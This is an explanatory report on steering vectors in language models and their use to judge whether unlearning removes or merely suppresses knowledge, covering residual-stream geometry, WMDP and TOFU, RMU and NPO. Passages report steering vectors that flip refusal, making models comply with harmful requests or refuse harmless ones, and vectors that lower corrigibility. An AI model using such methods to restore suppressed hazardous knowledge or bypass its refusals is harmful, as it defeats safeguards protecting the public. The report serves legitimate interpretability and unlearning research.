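# Fixed steering directions in language models and what they show about unlearning

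## Hidden states, directions and unlearning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Machine unlearning is a family of methods that change a trained model so that it no longer reproduces certain material, such as a private person's details, a copyrighted book or knowledge useful for building weapons. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the model's internal state while the model runs, to change what it writes. Some unlearning methods work similarly, by training the model to shift its own internal state whenever the forbidden material comes up. Measurements of that shift provide evidence about whether unlearning destroyed the knowledge or only kept it out of the model's output.

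### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model continues with "Paris". The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. One widely used model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A lookup table, called the embedding, then replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

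From this point on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer of a transformer, the network design behind these models, has two parts that add to it. Attention brings in information from other positions, so that the position of "in" can receive what earlier layers have computed at "Tower". Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, and the last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) gives the update at layer l as a plain sum, which reads, with h for the stream, a for the output of attention and m for the output of the MLP:

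h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

The value h(l) at one layer and one position is a hidden state, also called an activation.

The residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that whatever a layer adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. To delete something, a layer has to add its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components of attention and some MLP neurons do this.

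After the last layer, L, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line:

probabilities = softmax( LN(h(L)) · W )

LN is the final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. W is the output matrix, or unembedding matrix, with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The normalised hidden state and a token's column together give a single number, the token's logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so they add up to one. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits, so if the logit of "Paris" is 2 higher than that of "Rome", "Paris" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text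 and runs again.

### Length, dot product, cosine and projection

The geometry is easier to see with two numbers than with 4,096, so let the hidden state be h = (3, 4). Its length is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. A direction is a vector of length one, such as u = (1, 0). Dividing any nonzero vector by its length gives a direction, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results, so the dot product of h and u is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3.

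The projection of h on u is their dot product, 3, which measures how far h extends along u. Cosine alignment is the projection divided by the length of h, here 3/5 = 0.6. A cosine of 1 means h points exactly along u, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

A hidden state's projection on u can change while its cosine with u stays the same, and vice versa. Doubling the hidden state from (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles the projection from 3 to 6 but leaves the cosine at 0.6. If a later layer instead adds (0, 8) to (3, 4), the sum is (3, 12). The projection is still 3, but the length grows from 5 to about 12.4, so the cosine falls to 0.24. The layer removed nothing along u, so a falling cosine is not enough to show that a layer has erased a direction. In a model with 32 layers, 64 components add their output to the stream one after another, and this kind of dilution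 could happen at every step.

A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised final hidden state and that token's column in the output matrix, so a direction in the residual stream can favour one token over another. A vector in the stream that has a positive dot product with the column for "Paris" and a negative one with the column for "Rome" moves the prediction towards "Paris".

### Reading and swapping hidden states

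A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from hidden states, such as whether a question concerns biology. The version in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) computes σ(w · h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and training sets the vector w and the number b. Since w has as many entries as h, the probe in effect measures the component of h along one learned direction. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes probing as a common way to test whether the stream encodes a piece of information. Finding that information in the stream does not show that the model uses it. *Interpretability without actionability* reports that mechanistic methods could not correct a model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect.

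The logit lens, as *MicroLens* (2026) defines it, applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to a middle layer's hidden state to get an early prediction. It needs no training. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower". The lens can mislead because later layers may override a token that ranks first at layer 10, and because a middle layer may hold information in a form that the output matrix does not decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a passage on which the lens gives no interpretable predictions for the model GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Failing to find knowledge with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

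In activation patching, the researcher overwrites hidden states in one run with saved ones from another and observes the effect on the output, whereas probes and the logit lens leave the run unchanged (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For example, a researcher can save the hidden state at one layer and position while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then insert it in the same place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that hidden state was sufficient to produce the difference. If the output does not change, the relevant information was elsewhere. The same operation works between two models on a single prompt. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses it this way to compare a model before and after unlearning.

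### What unlearning aims at

An unlearning task divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the content the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds the rest. The model's behavior on the retain set should stay the same. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. The standard of comparison is a model trained in the same way but on the retain set alone, which this report calls the reference model. Many papers call it the "retrained model" or "retain model", while Zhang and colleagues use "reference model" for the model before unlearning.

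Training the reference model means retraining from scratch, which researchers often call the "gold standard" but which is often prohibitively expensive for today's models, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Thousands of people might ask for their data to be deleted, and each request could require another run. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors face a further obstacle because they have no access to the proprietary training data.

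Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data is the gold standard for unlearning. It guarantees that the data had no influence on the model, but not that the model can't produce similar content. Bogen and colleagues observe that a developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrains may still end up with a model that can produce something like Spiderman, because models generalise beyond the examples they have seen.

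### Methods that train on outputs

Most of the methods that need less compute continue training briefly with a new objective, and many define that objective in terms of the model's output probabilities.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. The loss is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability. Zhang and colleagues found that this method soon ruins the model. The updates do not weaken once the answer has become improbable, so the model keeps drifting from its original state until it produces gibberish. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, which partly preserves the model's other abilities.

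Another approach trains the model to give a substitute answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more probable, relative to the other, than it was before training. For unlearning, the preferred answer is some version of "I don't know" and the other is the true answer. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, found this objective unstable and instead trained on the substitute answers with the ordinary loss. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) includes both methods.

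Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is DPO without the preferred answer. Let r be the probability that the model now gives the forbidden answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Differentiating this expression gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. With β = 1, the multiplier has shrunk to about 0.02 by the time the answer has a hundredth of its former probability, and the push fades out on examples that the model has already unlearned. As β approaches zero the multiplier stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly.

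Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a model so that its hidden states on the data to be forgotten move towards one fixed random vector. The training objective does not include the model's output probabilities.

### TOFU, WMDP and MMLU

To judge any of these methods, it helps to know exactly what the model has learned and from where. Maini and colleagues made this possible with TOFU, a test set of 4,000 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 generated about 200 invented authors, with 20 pairs for each. Because the authors are fictional, an ordinary pretrained model has learned nothing about them. The experimenter first teaches the model about them by fine-tuning, a short round of further training, and then tries to make it unlearn a forget set, which covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

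The design also lets the reference model be trained with little compute. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) argues that fine-tuning a pretrained model on the retain set alone amounts to retraining from scratch, because the forget set was not in the pretraining data.

Maini and colleagues measured how much of the true answer's wording appears in the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before fine-tuning on TOFU and 0.98 after. Dorna and colleagues warn that such overlap measures can pick up stock phrasing instead of the fact itself.

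Maini and colleagues therefore also computed the ratio between the probability of false answers and that of a reworded true answer, and used a statistical test to check whether its distribution differed between the unlearned model and the reference model. With two authors to forget, the test distinguished the two models for all four methods they tried. With more authors to forget, the models that the test did not distinguish from the reference model had become unusable. NPO later did better, and Zhang and colleagues report reasonable results with half of the authors in the forget set.

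WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that models picked up in pretraining. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that lie close to hazardous knowledge without containing the most sensitive parts. Dorna and colleagues count 3,668 questions, each with four options. The option with the highest logit counts as the model's answer, and guessing yields 25%. A score near 25% is the usual sign that unlearning has worked. This standard is weaker than TOFU's, because a proper reference model would require a new pretraining run without the hazardous texts.

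MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a general multiple-choice test that researchers run alongside WMDP to see what else a model has lost. Some of its subjects, such as virology and computer security, are closely related to the forget data, so scores by subject also show how well a method removed the targeted knowledge without removing related knowledge.

### Removal and suppression

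A model can score low on the forget set either because unlearning removed the knowledge, leaving nothing to recover, or because it suppressed the knowledge, which is still in the model but does not reach the output.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intended to remove knowledge or suppress it. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and training towards "I don't know" as suppression. They also class RMU as suppression, although Li and colleagues, whose project produced it, present unlearning as a way to remove hazardous knowledge directly. This classification doesn't establish what a method actually does, since it may not work as its designers intended. Ren and colleagues themselves discuss findings that supposed removal may in practice act like suppression.

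When a model stops giving an answer, its outputs cannot show which layers changed, or whether the knowledge is gone or only kept from the output. This is because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a later layer can cancel what earlier layers added. For example, two models might both stop answering "Paris". In the first, no layer adds anything that favours "Paris". In the second, the layers up to the 25th still add what favours "Paris", and the 26th adds the negative of it. The two models can have the same final hidden state, and therefore identical logits, while their intermediate hidden states differ. Switching off the 26th layer's contribution in the second model would bring the answer back.

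## How a steering vector is made and added

In the last example, the 26th layer suppresses "Paris" by adding a vector to the residual stream. A researcher can also add a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Researchers compute most of these vectors from the model's own hidden states on contrasting inputs.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants a vector that makes a model's text happier. The first step is to collect pairs of inputs that differ in mood and in as little else as possible. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. The researcher then runs the model on every sentence and records the hidden state at one layer and one token position, for instance the last token. With h₊ for the hidden state on a happy sentence, h₋ for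 the one on its sad partner and N pairs, the vector is the average difference:

v = (1/N) · Σ (h₊ − h₋)

This equals the mean hidden state on the happy sentences minus the mean on the sad ones, hence the name "difference in means". The happy and sad sentences do not have to be paired. The subtraction also works on the hidden states of two models given the same inputs, such as a model before and after unlearning.

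Finally, the researcher runs the model on a new prompt and adds the vector, multiplied by a coefficient α, at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards happy text and a negative one towards sad text. The remaining layers process h′ as they would any other hidden state. The weights do not change, so the steering ends as soon as the researcher stops adding the vector.

### One pair of prompts

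Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* that a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", can be enough. Earlier methods had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, but their method, Activation Addition, needs only one run of the model on each prompt. It pads the shorter prompt with spaces, records the hidden states at every token position and subtracts them position by position. It then adds the resulting short sequence of vectors to the first few positions of the user's prompt.

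Most of the experiments used GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. When a vector made from "weddings" minus a blank prompt was added at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. In another test, the vector made the token "bride" about five times as probable on average.

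Subtracting the second prompt's vector can change the output. When Turner and colleagues added the "Love" vector alone to the prompt "I hate you because", the model insulted the reader. When they added "Love" minus "Hate", it wrote a declaration of love.

### Does the vector merely insert a word?

A vector made from the word "weddings" might do no more than typing "weddings" into the prompt. Turner and colleagues tested this possibility with the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector and the prompt "I think you're". They took the vector from three places in GPT-2-XL and added it at layer 20 each time.

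The ordinary vector, taken from layer 20 and added with a coefficient of 10, produced a stream of insults. The difference between the two words' embeddings, before any layer had processed them, had at most a very small effect. The vector from layer 2 made the continuations noticeably angrier, but some were insults and others compliments. Turner and colleagues concluded that most of the effect comes from what the layers compute from the words, and that the first two layers already contribute a good deal.

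The comparison did not control for vector length. The researchers' own measurements show that hidden states are much shorter at early layers than at layer 20, with a large jump between the embeddings and layer 2. Ten times the embedding difference is therefore a much smaller addition at layer 20 than ten times the ordinary vector, and it may have failed partly for that reason. A comparison at equal length would have tested this. The evidence is also limited to the researchers' reading of continuations from one old model, and the anger vector did not work when they tried it on Llama-1-13B.

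A second test used numbers. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text, so lower is better. Turner and colleagues divided the perplexity of the altered model by that of the original:

| | Adding the wedding vector | Typing "weddings" before the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Typing the word and adding the vector helped about equally on sentences about weddings. On other sentences, typing the word raised perplexity by 13%, while adding the vector barely changed it. This result is better evidence that the vector does something other than insert a word, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of how angry a text sounds.

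### Many pairs

A vector from one pair also contains whatever else distinguishes those two prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters, one for the answer that shows the behavior and one for its opposite. The method records the hidden state at the answer letter. It adds the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

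They tested seven behaviors on Llama 2 Chat. One was corrigibility, here meaning a model's readiness to let people change it. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57, which rose to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. The method worked less well for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The probability of the sycophantic answer went from 0.63 to 0.60 when they added the vector and to 0.56 when they subtracted it. On a sample of MMLU, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

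According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Representation Engineering turns pairs into a direction by taking the first principal component of their differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. The thesis itself uses the plain average, which it calls simpler and well supported.

### What subtraction cancels and what it leaves

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, and the second number mostly reflects the profession. The happy chef's state is (4, 7) and the sad chef's is (1, 6), while the happy teacher's is (5, 2) and the sad teacher's is (2, 3). Subtracting sad from happy gives (3, 1) for the chefs and (3, −1) for the teachers, and the average of these differences is (3, 0). The subtraction removes most of what the two states in each pair have in common, and the averaging cancels the small differences that remain in the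 second number.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, tested steering vectors made with and without a subtraction. They averaged GPT-J's hidden states on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added this mean to its hidden states on new prompts. The 6-billion-parameter model then answered 32% of the capital questions correctly. Mean-centring, which subtracts a general average from the vector, raised this to 64%. It raised accuracy from 21% to 31% for turning words into their antonyms, and by only two percentage points for capitalising words, which already worked 93% of the time.

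More pairs make the vector more stable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from small samples with one from 500 pairs, on 36 datasets. On most of them, the cosine similarity to the 500-pair vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. But a stable vector can still be the wrong one, because averaging preserves any difference that all the pairs share, such as length if the happy sentences were also longer than the sad ones.

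In the multiple-choice format, the answer letter could be a confound. Panickssery and colleagues found that the hidden states at the answer always separate by letter, A or B. If the answer that shows the behavior were always (A), the vector would include the difference between the two letters. That difference cancels only if the answer showing the behavior is (A) about as often as (B).

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound. They built vectors for ten concepts, each the mean for the concept minus the mean over all classes, from examples of which about 90% came from one group of topics. The resulting vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the vector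 still contained the information about the concept, mixed with information about the topic.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a vector that raised accuracy by pushing the model towards one label, without improving its logic. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and it always answered "entailment". For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. A vector made from the model's successes minus its failures raised accuracy on the failed types of question to 100%, but the correct answer to those questions was always "contradiction". When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector on types of question that the model had got right 99.6% of the time, accuracy fell to 40.4%, because the model now called valid conclusions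 contradictions. Using the first principal component instead of the mean gave a similar accuracy of 44.2%.

One way to check a vector before using it is to project the hidden states of both sets onto it and measure how far apart they are. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the discriminability index d′ for this, which is roughly the distance between the two means relative to the spread around them. A high d′ shows that the sets differ along the vector, but the difference might come from topic, length or answer letter, so a separate test like Yuan and Vlachos's is more informative.

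A steering vector that works on average may fail on some inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found large variation between examples and traced much of it to biases towards particular tokens and answer positions. Simple changes to the data did not remove the problem.

### Vectors trained by gradient descent

A researcher can also choose the vector by its effect on the output. Training freezes the model's weights, adds αv at one layer and adjusts only v, so that the model gives a higher probability to example texts with the desired property. For a text y that answers a prompt x, the usual loss is

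−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y, h ← h + αv)

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, added a preference objective. Training favors text with the concept over an ordinary answer to the same prompt when the vector is present, and favors the ordinary answer when the model runs without any positive component along the vector. They used 72 pairs of answers for each concept.

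AxBench, a benchmark for steering, makes it possible to compare such vectors with a difference in means. The model has to answer an instruction while working in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rates the concept, the relevance to the instruction and the fluency from 0 to 2 each. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three is low. These are the scores for layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, as Wu and colleagues and Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, report them:

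| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Trained with the coefficient fixed at 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Trained with BiPO, an older preference objective | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Trained on example texts with varying coefficients | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Trained with the 2025 preference objective | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| Trained together with its coefficient, added at four prompt tokens (2026) | 0.803 | 0.905 |
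| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 |

The best trained vectors score almost three times as high as the difference in means, and on the smaller model they also beat a written instruction. But two of the trained versions score lower than the difference in means. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) lists other drawbacks of learned methods: more complex training, less interpretability and more settings to tune.

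Some of the gap may come from confounds rather than the lack of training. Xenos and colleagues computed their vectors without gradient descent, but kept only the part of the difference in directions where the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. In their own AxBench runs with Gemma-2-9B, this method scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the plain difference and 1.03 for prompting. Their set-up differs from that of Bao and colleagues, so these scores cannot be compared directly with those of trained vectors.

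The difference in means records how two sets of hidden states differ. Training instead selects a vector for its effect on the output, and it could find one that works even though the model does not use that direction for the concept. This gives the difference in means an advantage for measuring what a model does, which steering scores do not capture.

### Random vectors as a control

Any large enough disturbance changes a model's output, so the effect of steering is hard to interpret without a control, usually a random vector of the same length. In 1,600 dimensions, such a vector is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, so adding it shows the effect of a disturbance of that size without the concept.

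Turner and colleagues made a vector of random numbers and scaled it to the length of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at each position. With a coefficient of 1, it changed the text little. With a coefficient of 10, the output shifted noticeably but stayed about as coherent. The random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. The total change in the output is therefore a poor sign that a direction carries a concept, because it doesn't show which tokens became more probable.

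Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of control in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, where they applied steering vectors during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. On a test of school mathematics, a small model scored 59.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 64.1% with their vectors and 54.8% with random ones. The control was not exact, because the coefficient was 0.5 for the random vectors and 0.1 for the others. RMU uses a random vector differently, as the target of the training.

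### Layer, positions and coefficient

The best layer is usually somewhere in the middle of the model, and researchers find it by testing different layers. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. In GPT-2-XL, the wedding vector worked best at layer 6, but Turner and colleagues found that a vector for conspiracy theories, a more abstract theme, worked better at layer 23. A layer that works well in one model family often does not work well in another. In Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, the default layer, 15, brought almost no gain, while layers 10, 13 and 19 all beat ordinary fine-tuning on the mathematics test.

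Some methods add vectors at several layers. Because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers add to it, adding αv at layers 10, 15 and 20 leaves 3αv in the stream after layer 20, unless the layers in between remove some of it. Steering at several layers with the same coefficient is therefore stronger than steering at one, and a fair comparison has to correct for that.

The token positions matter most for side effects. A vector added at every position disturbs the model throughout its answer. Bao and colleagues compared this with adding a trained vector at only four tokens of the prompt, which still affects the answer because attention carries information from the prompt to later positions. On a short version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B answered 93% correctly without steering, 4% with a preference-trained vector at every position, and 67% with one at four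 prompt tokens. The high steering scores in the table above are therefore little evidence of what else the model can still do. Turner and colleagues also found that adding a vector at the last position of the prompt reliably broke the syntax.

The coefficient α scales the steering vector v, but a coefficient of 5 can be a small push in one paper and a huge one in another because researchers apply it differently. Some multiply the raw difference, others first scale it to length one, and Xenos and colleagues make the coefficient proportional to the length of each token's hidden state. The strength of the push depends on the length of αv relative to the hidden state. In GPT-2-XL, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at a coefficient of 10 was nearly ten times as long as the hidden states it was added to. Turner and colleagues estimated that it made up about 90% of the stream after normalisation,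 yet the model still wrote fluent sentences. A wedding vector at layer 20 with a coefficient of 100 produced broken text.

Hidden states also tend to get larger from layer to layer, so adding the same vector at a later layer changes them proportionally less. Panickssery and colleagues point out that this could have biased their search for the best layer, because they used the same coefficient at every layer.

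Adding a steering vector usually changes the hidden state's length as well as its direction. For example, adding the steering vector v = (1, 0) to the hidden state h = (3, 4) with a coefficient of 3 gives (6, 4). The length rises from 5 to 7.2, and the cosine with v rises from 0.6 to 0.83. Chen and colleagues warn that a large coefficient can push hidden states outside the range that later layers were trained on. They also tested rotating the hidden state towards a target direction without changing its length. Rotation reached higher accuracy than addition at its best setting, but was more sensitive to the coefficient.

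### Directional ablation

Addition can strengthen or weaken a behavior. To find out whether a model depends on a direction, researchers remove it. For a vector v of length one, directional ablation is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Since h · v is the projection on v, the formula subtracts exactly the component that is there. The new projection is always zero.

Adding a negative vector differs from ablation, which subtracts an amount that depends on the input. For example, take v = (1, 0) and the hidden states (3, 4) and (−2, 5). Ablation gives (0, 4) and (0, 5), removing the component along v from both. Adding −3v gives (0, 4) and (−5, 5), which removes the component from the first state but makes it more negative in the second. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes it as a major limitation that addition ignores how much of the behavior is already present, so the same coefficient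 can lead to different results.

Ablation is also limited because zero is not necessarily the projection's normal value. If the projection is about 2 on ordinary inputs and 6 on inputs that trigger a behavior, setting it to zero leaves both groups below the ordinary value. In training, Wu and colleagues use a one-sided version that subtracts the component only when it is positive, so it would leave (−2, 5) unchanged.

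Addition and ablation also differ in where researchers usually apply them. In the best-known study of a single direction, on how chat models refuse requests, the researchers added the vector at one layer but ablated it at every layer, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes. If they had ablated it at only one layer, later layers could have written the component back into the residual stream. Comparing the two operations in this setup therefore means comparing interventions that differ in the number of layers changed as well as in the formula.

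Ablation at every layer is equivalent to a change in the weights. The study of refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), gives the edit for every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − v vᵀ W

Here vᵀW contains the dot product of v with each column of W, and the edit subtracts each column's component along v. The matrix's output then has no component along v for any input. Once the edit covers the embedding and every layer's output, including any constant terms, their sum in the residual stream has no component along v either. The edited model needs no intervention while it runs. The same edit can test whether an unlearned model's lost answers return when one direction is removed.

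## What an added vector does to later layers and to the output

If a researcher adds αv to the hidden state at layer 15 of a model with 32 layers, the final hidden state is

h′(32) = h(32) + αv + Δ

where h(32) is the final state without steering. The term αv acts on the logits directly. Δ is the indirect effect, the total change in what layers 16 to 32 add because their input has changed.

### The direct path

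Leaving out Δ, the logit of a token whose column in the output matrix is w equals

w · (h + αv) / n

where n is the number by which the final normalisation divides. The vector contributes α(w · v)/n to this logit. But n grows with the length of h + αv, so a large α also shrinks whatever the prompt contributed.

Take two prompts with the final hidden states (3, 4) and (−3, 4). Let the column for "Paris" be (4, 0), the column for "Rome" (0, 4) and the steering vector v = (1, 0). To keep the numbers simple, let n be the length of the state. The table gives the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", and the resulting probability of "Paris":

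| Coefficient | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 (31%) | −5.6 (0.4%) |
| 1 | 0.0 (50%) | −5.4 (0.5%) |
| 5 | 1.8 (86%) | −1.8 (14%) |
| 100 | 3.8 (98%) | 3.8 (98%) |

The two prompts still lead to opposite answers at a coefficient of 5, but at 100 they lead to the same answer because the prompt contributes almost nothing to the normalised state. On the first prompt, the logit of "Rome" falls from 3.2 to about 0.2, although v has no component along the column for "Rome". A model can't write a coherent sentence if its next-token probabilities hardly depend on the preceding text, which may be why the wedding vector produced broken text in GPT-2-XL at a coefficient of 100.

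A vector added at the last layer can affect the output only directly, since no layer comes after it. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained such vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems while keeping the model's weights fixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one vector at the last layer raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 14% to 29%, while training all the weights instead raised it to 44%.

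This vector was closest to the column for the token "To". When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt and ran the unmodified model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, so most of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from a better first word. In Llama-3.1-8B the favored word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

The vector was present at every position but mainly changed the first word of the answer. This follows from softmax, because the same increase in a token's logit matters only where the token was already a plausible continuation. If a token's logit rises by 2 and the others stay the same, a probability of 50% becomes 88%, while a probability of 0.01% becomes only 0.07%.

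### How later layers respond

A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each output number changes for a small change in each input number. If J is the Jacobian of what the next layer adds to the stream, a small shift αv becomes approximately α(v + Jv) after that layer. For example, if v = (1, 0) and Jv = (−0.3, 0.5), the shift becomes α(0.7, 0.5). The layer has cancelled 30% of the vector and added a perpendicular component. Repeating this calculation for every remaining layer gives an estimate of the whole indirect effect.

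The linear estimate is accurate only for small shifts. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) measures the error as the difference between the actual response and the linear prediction, divided by the prediction, and finds that the prediction holds only within a limited range of sizes. Outside that range, the behavior can even reverse, as in Llama-2-7B, where tiny random disturbances grow from layer to layer but large ones shrink (*Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, 2026). Steering vectors, such as the anger vector in GPT-2-XL, are often large, so a Jacobian computed at the unsteered state may predict their effect poorly.

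During ordinary processing, layers also cancel part of the previous layer's output. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighboring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, these outputs had an average cosine of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. They suggest this helps explain why steering often needs large coefficients. It can't be the whole explanation, because they found no such correction in GPT-2, where Turner and colleagues also used large coefficients.

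Sinii and colleagues measured how a trained vector shifts the hidden states at each later layer by subtracting the unsteered states from the steered ones. One layer after the vector was added, the shifts for different tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their average. The similarity then fell, though it stayed above 0.3 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and rose again towards the final layers. These shifts were almost perpendicular to the vectors the researchers had trained at those later layers. Adding a vector at an early layer therefore does not simply produce the vector trained at a later one, even if both improve the same test score.

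### What attention and the MLPs contribute

Attention compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position and at the current one. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. A steering vector can change this output by changing the weights, through the queries and keys, or by changing the values.

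Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, separated these routes for refusal. They made difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and added them at every position of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Depending on its sign, the vector made the models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. The researchers then blocked one route at a time and measured how much of the effect disappeared, averaged over the models and both kinds of request:

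| What they blocked | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All changes to the attention weights | 8.83% |
| All changes to the values | 64.00% |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to the values | 47.00% |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to the MLPs' inputs | 45.17% |

To block changes to the attention weights, they ran the model without steering at each step, saved its attention weights and inserted them into the steered run. This removed at most 15% of the steering effect in any one model and test. The vector therefore worked mostly by changing the content that attention passes on and the input to the MLPs. The percentages for the different routes do not add up to 100 because the routes interact.

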